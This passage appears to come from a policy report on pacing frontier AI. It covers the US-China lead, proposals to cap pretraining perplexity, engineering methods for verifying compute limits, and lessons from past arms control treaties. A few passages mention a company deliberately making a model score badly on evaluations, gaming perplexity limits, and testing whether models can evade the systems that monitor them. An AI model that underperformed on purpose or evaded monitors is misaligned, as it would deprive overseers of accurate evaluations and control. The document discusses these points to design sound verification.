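A limit on American companies alone could last only as long as their lead over Chinese ones, which Finke puts at seven months and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. The lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download, matters too, because a group outside any agreement can start from one of them. The best are Chinese. In early December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was ahead of the others on the index used in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

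Open-weight models are improving a little more slowly than the leading models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the best open-weight reasoning models gain about 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. At the frontier's pace, a seven-month lead is worth about 9.7 points. If the leaders stopped, open-weight developers would close that gap in about nine months at their present pace.

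If only the United States capped training, foreign developers would probably slow down without new leading models to copy, which is why the AI Futures Project expects them to take about a year to catch up. But the cap would not stop American researchers from discovering better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would build up unused methods, which others could steal or learn about through leaks. An American limit would therefore last longer if the companies also had good security.

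Comparing public models may give a misleading picture of the lead. Anthropic's figures of 4 December include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released, and 机器之心 notes that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A government deciding how long it could safely wait would need to know about both sides' unreleased models, and public estimates of the lead cannot provide that information.

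The lead also appears small when converted into compute. If efficiency triples every year, a developer seven months behind on methods could match the leader by using about 1.9 times as much compute. A follower outside a cap could do this while the cap limited the leader's compute.

### Capping perplexity instead

A government or a group of companies could avoid part of the erosion by limiting the result of pretraining rather than the compute used for it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict.

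When a model reads a text, it gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to that average, so better predictions lower both. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

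Better algorithms reduce loss, just as more compute does. A limit on loss would therefore catch pretraining improvements that a cap on FLOP misses, regardless of how many sites a developer used. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass agreed levels until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not propose a first level or a starting date.

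Stanciuc thinks this is urgent because of OpenAI's figures. By his account, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and the latest models have a loss below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

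The evidence for the change comes from 13 models and a small set of test text from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would inflate their results on a code test. Ivanov's results ease this worry slightly, because he measured open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and the choice of text made little difference to his conclusions.

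Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees serious problems in using it as a limit. According to Faisal, Kaplan argues that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, better than o3's 0.90, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, but with a smaller gap in scores, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

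Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as even less favourable to the proposal. He thinks the company's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If companies had adopted a limit at GPT-4's level in 2023, it would barely have affected OpenAI's progress until late 2025. It would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

Ivanov offers the best estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He calculated how the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 depended on perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the full rate for open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity would therefore cut the speed of progress roughly in half at best, if the same relationship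 holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov calls "far from given".

The real slowdown could well be smaller. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, which might speed up the remaining half of progress. Kaplan worries that this would also push companies towards small pretrained models followed by heavier and possibly less safe training. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Even so, they support the limit, because a partial slowdown would give some extra time and companies could add further restrictions later.

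They also explain how a company might cheat. Perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that appears in the text, so a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but to catch subtler versions, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden capabilities. Some cases would be hard to judge even then, for instance if a company had a legitimate reason to stop training its models to predict the next token.

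Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, a test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to the danger than perplexity is, and a capability score would have caught o3. But a developer learns that score only after building the model, whereas it can forecast perplexity before a run is finished. A company could also make a model score badly on purpose.

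All of these measures are harder to use between rival countries than a limit on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts and in different units, so their published curves cannot be compared directly. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral body could easily fix that with a shared set of test texts. It would be much harder to persuade the United States and China to let each other's inspectors test secret models, or read the code and data behind them. Inspectors can count chips without this access, so an international agreement would probably have to start by limiting compute, and leave perplexity and capability scores to rules that each country enforces on its own companies.

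## Engineering work on verification: what could be checked, and how soon

Inspectors cannot judge what a country is doing with its AI chips until they know how many it has and where they are. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose first locating the chips, then ruling out the sites that could not carry out a large training run, and finally finding out what the remaining sites are doing. Governments could start locating chips almost immediately, but finding out what the sites are doing depends on equipment that engineers have only begun to test.

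### Counting and locating the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies make them. A register would record each chip's identity number as it left the factory and track the chip to a data centre. No international register exists yet, though setting one up would take more administrative work than new technology. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the most promising ways of giving each chip an identity that nobody can copy still need research.

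A register started today would also require finding the chips already in use. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might stay unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 3% of them, gathered in one place, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But most are probably scattered among small owners. Their value would also fall over time, since a working register would make it hard to replace them with newer chips.

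If a chip's owner is known but the building it is in is not, timing the chip's replies can help locate it. A trusted server sends a request that only that chip can answer and measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

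In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar lists this method among those that could be ready in about a year. The method gives little information while chips are in transit or storage. Today's chips may also fail to protect their secret identity keys from a determined government, so the method is better suited to checks on companies than to checks between rival states.

Satellites can help find large undeclared data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes software that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Satellites are therefore a reasonable safeguard for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but a poor one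 for the treaty's limit, and a government that worked hard at concealment might hide an even larger site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the treaty, considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep training across many small sites secret (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026).

### Inspecting data centres and setting some aside

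Visiting a declared data centre requires no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. The work is slow and needs the host's consent. Avellar suggests guided video tours as a cheaper alternative, but an operator could stage one or fake it with AI.

Inspectors can also confirm fairly easily that a machine is switched off, so governments could verify a complete shutdown of particular clusters now. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the fallback when other checks leave too much doubt. Verifying a cap on training is much harder if the same chips keep serving customers. Most of the engineering work addresses that problem, because few governments would want to leave so much expensive hardware idle.

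Some sites would need little attention because their chips are too weak or too few. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in March 2026, says that most ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips do not need monitoring for now, but that the list of monitored chips will have to grow as algorithms improve.

Inspectors could also make a powerful data centre unsuitable for large training runs by slowing the connections between its chips. During training, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes, at two bytes each. A model answering customers sends out only a few bytes per token of text. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need access to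 the building but not to anyone's code.

They think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. But Ansari reports a warning that newer training methods can work with about a hundred times less communication between chips, so the limits might have to be tightened until they interfered with ordinary use. A more permanent answer would be chips designed so that they can run models but cannot train them, which nobody makes yet. Several companies now sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI notes that a determined state might still be able to train on them.

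### Telling training from other work

At the remaining sites, inspectors have to find out whether the chips are training models. During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data and update the model's parameters, which creates a recognisable pattern in their electricity use. Three experiments in 2026 tested whether a monitor could detect this pattern.

The cheapest method uses readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine such readings once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Its software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and misidentified other work as training 3.06% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised training, which were absent from the data used to develop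 the software.

The method also assumes that the chip's owner cannot falsify the readings, which current chips do not guarantee. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines substitutes based on how long a chip takes to do set tasks and how it uses memory. These give statistical signs of activity without relying on the chip's own reports.

An external sensor avoids the problem of false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to record the electric current in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. From the current alone, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to their software.

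Both experiments taught software to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current during permitted work and had a monitor raise an alarm when the current looked like anything else. Inspectors using this method would not have to foresee every way of disguising training. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

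Three seconds is far faster than an agreement needs, even if a cheat could finish training in a month or two. Scale is the harder problem, because a data centre with 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's rate. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of chips together. That works if false alarms occur independently, but thousands of chips running the same permitted program might all raise one at the same time.

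Kimpson's test used one chip, a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor. The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. With one flawed set of reference recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it would have seemed to be working perfectly. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running known training work and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm.

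### Checking the operator's records

To check whether a training run stayed under the cap, inspectors would need to know its total size, which even a perfect sensor would not show. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping accounts of compute, in which the operator declares every job and inspectors check that the declared jobs leave too little computing time for a forbidden run.

A lower cap requires inspectors to account for a larger share of the chips' work. At 40% of peak speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Inspectors would have to account for at least 60% of that work to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, and at least 99.6% to rule out one of 10²⁴.

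*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to stop an operator from changing its records later. Devices on the data centre's cables would calculate hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, for all the traffic. Inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. If inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hashes and show that the declared work accounted for that traffic.

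Inspectors could then repeat part of the work on other machines. They would not need to repeat much. Suppose that 0.4% of the records are false, the share that a secret run of 10²⁴ would take up in the example above. If inspectors check *n* records at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − 0.996ⁿ,

which reaches 95% with about 750 checks. This assumes that the records cover everything the chips did and that every check gives the right answer.

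Repeated calculations do not always match, because different machines round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that recomputing sections of training produced only small differences, which grew with the length of the section. Inspectors could therefore check short sections and accept small differences.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, combines these ideas into a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. Its target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The goal is installation in weeks or months, but the draft lists many unsolved problems, including how to tap the fastest cables, how to power the devices securely, and how to tell cheating from a fault. If every mismatch counted as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if both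 sides routinely blamed faults, a cheat could use the same excuse.

Engineers are now building parts of such a system. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo, which published the piece, is working on a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. This description comes from the builders and includes no results, so it doesn't show how well either system works.

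In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace the repeated calculations. Such a proof lets an outsider confirm that someone carried out a calculation correctly without seeing the private data in it. The working draft cites a test in which one A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip could probably have done the processing itself in about half a second. Because proving takes more than a thousand times as long as the original work, such proofs could cover a small sample of a training run but not all of it.

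In proof of training, a related idea, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals so that inspectors can recompute the steps between them. Ansari says nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

### Meters inside the chips

A chip that counted its own operations would make the accounts much simpler. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could falsify them. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that would spread 10,000 security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The chip would stop working when its authorised allowance ran out. Another design puts the AI chip and a separate monitoring processor inside a sealed case that erases its secrets if anyone opens it.

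Neither design has a working prototype. Plan A's kill switches would need similar hardware if they were part of the chips, and that hardware has not been built either. Ansari repeats a 2024 estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that about four more years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Attaching a separate monitor to existing chips would avoid most of the wait for new chips, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

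Ansari argues that these devices should leave evidence of tampering, because even a government with an excellent laboratory could not secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time. The devices do not have to be impossible to defeat. The greater danger is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, since every chip would then have it.

### Employees as a source

Employees may reveal activity that technical monitoring cannot detect. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about research that leaves little trace in a data centre. Neither method needs new technology, but a government can punish people who talk or choose who is interviewed. Both are probably more dependable for American companies than for a secret military project in either country, and nobody has measured how often they would work.

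### What the inspectors would learn

Governments also have reason to fear what inspectors might learn. One data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector checking a training run could discover how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. A rival could use all of this in a later crisis.

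Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. As AI improves, it can extract more secrets from the same records, including records that inspectors collected years earlier. A government that foresees this will allow less access, which leaves the other side less certain and likely to demand more access. Daley argues that how much uncertainty to accept is a political choice, and that opponents of an agreement can always point to one more way to cheat. The problem is smaller within a single country, because the government can order its companies to open their records to embedded evaluators.

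Engineers hope to let inspectors learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. In the general method, as Lawfare describes it, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Dong is discussing safety checks on AI models rather than a cap on training, but the remark shows that the approach has some appeal in China.

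It is hard to find a computer that both sides trust to run the program. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working draft proposes using at least three computers from different supply chains, so that both sides don't have to trust the same one. The inspected country would trust one, the inspecting country another, and a third party the last. The computers would sit in a sealed room inside the data centre, repeat the same calculation and release an answer only if their results matched.

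The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. These arrangements would limit what inspectors learned from the official checks, but could not stop a rival from combining the results with satellite images, company records and its own spying.

### How soon

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, and those that a treaty between rivals most needs were generally the least developed. The table adds time estimates where the sources give them.

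| Method | Ansari's rating | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | None needed |
| Chip register | Near-term | No estimate |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term | About a year |
| Recognising training from power and similar signals | Usable now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term | No estimate |
| Proof of training | Needs research | No estimate |
| Metering inside chips | Needs research | 5.5 to 8 years, including deployment |
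| Training runs that start only with every party's cryptographic approval | Speculative | No estimate |

The three experiments on recognising training came out after this review, which noted that nobody had systematically tested the method against deliberate disguise. The experiments make the "near-term" rating more plausible, though none monitored a working data centre.

If chip companies began work on built-in meters in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated software engineering are roughly right, that will be too late for the first limits. Ansari adds that the meters depend on a few companies' continued dominance of chipmaking, which may not last that long.

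Harack, Trager and colleagues were more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published at Oxford in July 2025. They assumed that algorithms would improve quickly, that developers could train efficiently across many sites, and that governments would want checks on very sensitive work without revealing its secrets. Their main findings were that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology, that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, and that research and policy work now would make later agreements easier. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres but could after a few years of serious effort, including installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had verified.

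Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the methods Scher and Thiergart list require years of research. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart assume great political will and rely on intrusive inspection where technology is missing, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments could accept without exposing their secrets. How soon verification is possible therefore depends partly on how much each government is willing to reveal.

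Experts disagree much more about hardware that rival states could both rely on. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Neither end of that range has strong support because there have been so few field tests.

American and Chinese researchers have started to work on verification together, which may be the most encouraging development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by American, British and Chinese researchers, describes three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, the first includes inspections and interviews, the second cryptographic methods, and the third monitoring equipment in chips and data centres. The paper calls for research on methods that both countries can trust and stresses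 that the mechanisms are at different stages of development. It commits neither government to anything, but Washington and Beijing are more likely to accept equipment that their own experts helped to design and test.

Two governments that wanted to cap training in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and perhaps early versions of the external sensors, and accept that each would learn some of the other's secrets. If they found that unacceptable, they could agree to switch off some large clusters instead. Inspectors could confirm this without seeing any code or data, but both countries would lose the use of the chips in those clusters.

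## Past security regimes: which limits held, which failed, and why

Since the First World War, rival governments have agreed to limit battleships, nuclear tests, missiles, germ weapons and poison gas. Some limits lasted for decades, while others collapsed or never took effect. To judge what they mean for compute controls, it helps to know whether rivals could detect a violation, which countries each limit bound, what a country could gain by cheating, what penalty it faced and how the limit ended.

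### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department. The experts did not think inspections alone would be enough, so they proposed a new United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous nuclear work itself. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement broke down. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

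President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He opened his speech by offering a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

The two sides could not agree on the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and could keep making more until then. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to give up both at once. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would know much more about which Soviet sites to target.

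The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, which moved the early risk from the Soviet Union to the United States. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. The United States would then have disarmed before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

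Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that ordering its steps better would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already decided to build a bomb, and many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch also put much of his effort into the veto, an issue that hardly mattered because a serious violation would have ended the treaty and left the other members free to respond.

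A study discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject a pacing deal for the same reason. The order of steps would matter again. Plan A has the United States and China both declare their compute at the start, which is fairer than Baruch's survey, but a list of data centres is still more useful to whichever country is better able to attack them.

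### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships for 14 years without inspectors. It allowed the United States and Britain each 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new ship of these types could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years.

Inspectors were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the British Admiralty's view that there could be "no real doubt" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies and newspapers would report a new battleship long before it was ready, giving rivals time to start building their own. A navy could hide a small excess of tonnage but would gain little from it.

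After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, navies shifted their competition to cruisers, which the treaty restricted less than battleships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could build, so navies built large numbers close to the maximum size. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by 10% or more. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed much of the loophole on numbers.

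Japan's naval leaders resented the smaller share of warships that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed them. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. Good monitoring gave the other countries two years' warning, but it could not persuade Japan to stay in the treaty.

### Germ weapons and poison gas

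The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but could not prove it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the violation had lasted some 17 years without any real penalty.

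Members later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and might expose secrets from American companies and biodefence research. A germ weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors would need to see a great deal to tell them apart.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has inspectors. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The convention also covers private industry. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year has to declare this, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes has to admit inspectors. These rules are probably the closest precedent for compute thresholds,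 since they apply to commercial companies and leave ordinary production legal.

Enforcement has been weaker. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes, and went on using chemical weapons. After a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days. Syrian forces used chemical weapons again the following year, and members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

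The contrast between the chemical and biological weapons conventions suggests that inspections help, but the chemical convention also banned weapons that its most powerful members valued much less. By the 1990s the American and Soviet armed forces had little use for poison gas, whereas Soviet commanders in the 1970s still thought germ weapons were worth having.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

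In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, partly through radioactive dust. Underground tests were harder to detect because they could resemble small earthquakes. To check for them, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

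The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. But the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 1,000 further tests underground, so the treaty reduced fallout without doing much to slow the arms race. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

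*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that an AI deal would look more like the Cuban missile crisis than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If so, the test ban that followed the crisis may show what to expect. A crisis can make governments willing to sign something quickly, but they will probably choose a rule that is easy to check and requires them to give up little. For AI, that might be a ban on extremely large training runs that neither side was planning.

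The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while all other members promise not to acquire them and receive access to civilian nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is part of the reason the number stayed low, but many countries also did not acquire nuclear weapons because the United States or the Soviet Union protected them.

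The International Atomic Energy Agency makes about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. It aims to detect within a month the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, because a country could turn the material into a weapon in weeks. Inspectors of AI would also have to base their deadlines on this kind of breakout time.

Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme partly at a site that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors missed it because they saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. In response, the agency began asking members in 1997 to accept wider inspections.

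Countries could also avoid the treaty's limits by staying out or leaving. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A member can leave with only three months' notice and keep the nuclear facilities it built while in the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids this weakness by making a departing country give up its chip clusters first.

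### Missiles

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, at 1,710 for the Americans and about 2,350 for the Soviets. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and both countries promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the freeze's success mainly to the satellites, because a similar American proposal had failed in 1964, when satellites were less capable.

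The agreement capped launchers but not warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands over the next decade. As with cruisers in the 1920s, the competition continued in weapons the agreement didn't limit. A cap on training compute would have the same weakness if developers could make up for it with better algorithms or by using more compute to run finished models.

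The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two countries signed at the same time, restricted missile defences. From 1974 it allowed each side only one site with 100 interceptors. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that American officials used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union all at once. People can therefore support the same limit for different reasons, which is encouraging for any alliance between those who fear AI and those who fear China.

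In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The treaty survived six years of argument because one radar could not have protected the Soviet Union from an attack. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences after giving the required six months' notice.

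The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 of them and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and kept a post outside one of the other's missile factories until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended.

American officials believe that in the late 2000s Russia began testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They accused Russia publicly in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of such missiles. American commanders estimated that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a member. Russia's cheating and China's growing missile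 force both gave the United States reason to leave.

China's absence from nuclear arms treaties mattered less when its forces were small. The Quincy Institute notes that the main American–Soviet and American–Russian agreements left out China and other nuclear powers, whose smaller arsenals did not threaten the limits. The last of these agreements, New START, allowed each side 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia stopped taking part in its transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that President Trump cited China's absence as a reason to let the treaty expire, and that China refuses to discuss limits until the United States and Russia reduce their stockpiles.

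By the same reasoning, an AI agreement could probably leave out most countries for several years, but it would have to include China, which is only months behind.

Penalties were weak or slow in most of these cases. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the public accusation and the American withdrawal in 2019 fit this complaint. That delay was tolerable for one type of missile, but it would be far too long if a secret training run could bring a decisive advantage within a year.

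### Why enough openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments seldom limit arms because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. A similar problem caused both the dispute over whether to allow seven inspections or three and the American objection to inspections for biological weapons.

In their model, one country can arm secretly and another wants to prevent it. Inspections have to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet, and they have to be better if cheating would succeed quickly or bring a large gain. But inspectors also learn other things, such as how well a base is defended. If they learn too much, their government may do better by attacking, or by building weapons of its own, than by keeping the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if

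*least openness that deters cheating* ≤ *most openness that is safe*.

Suppose a country can safely give inspectors enough access for a 60% chance of detecting a violation. In the earlier payoff example for AI, that would be enough to deter cheating if successful cheating was worth 10, which requires a 40% chance of detection, but not if it was worth 30, which requires 80%.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, no matter how fast a cheater could arm. With perfect monitoring, discovering a violation would return both countries to the race they would have had anyway, and they would have saved the cost of racing until then.

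This is a good argument for investing in inspection methods that protect secrets. It applies less well to AI, because a country that had stopped training might need months to bring back its staff and chips, and a country that cheated would keep the head start it gained in that time.

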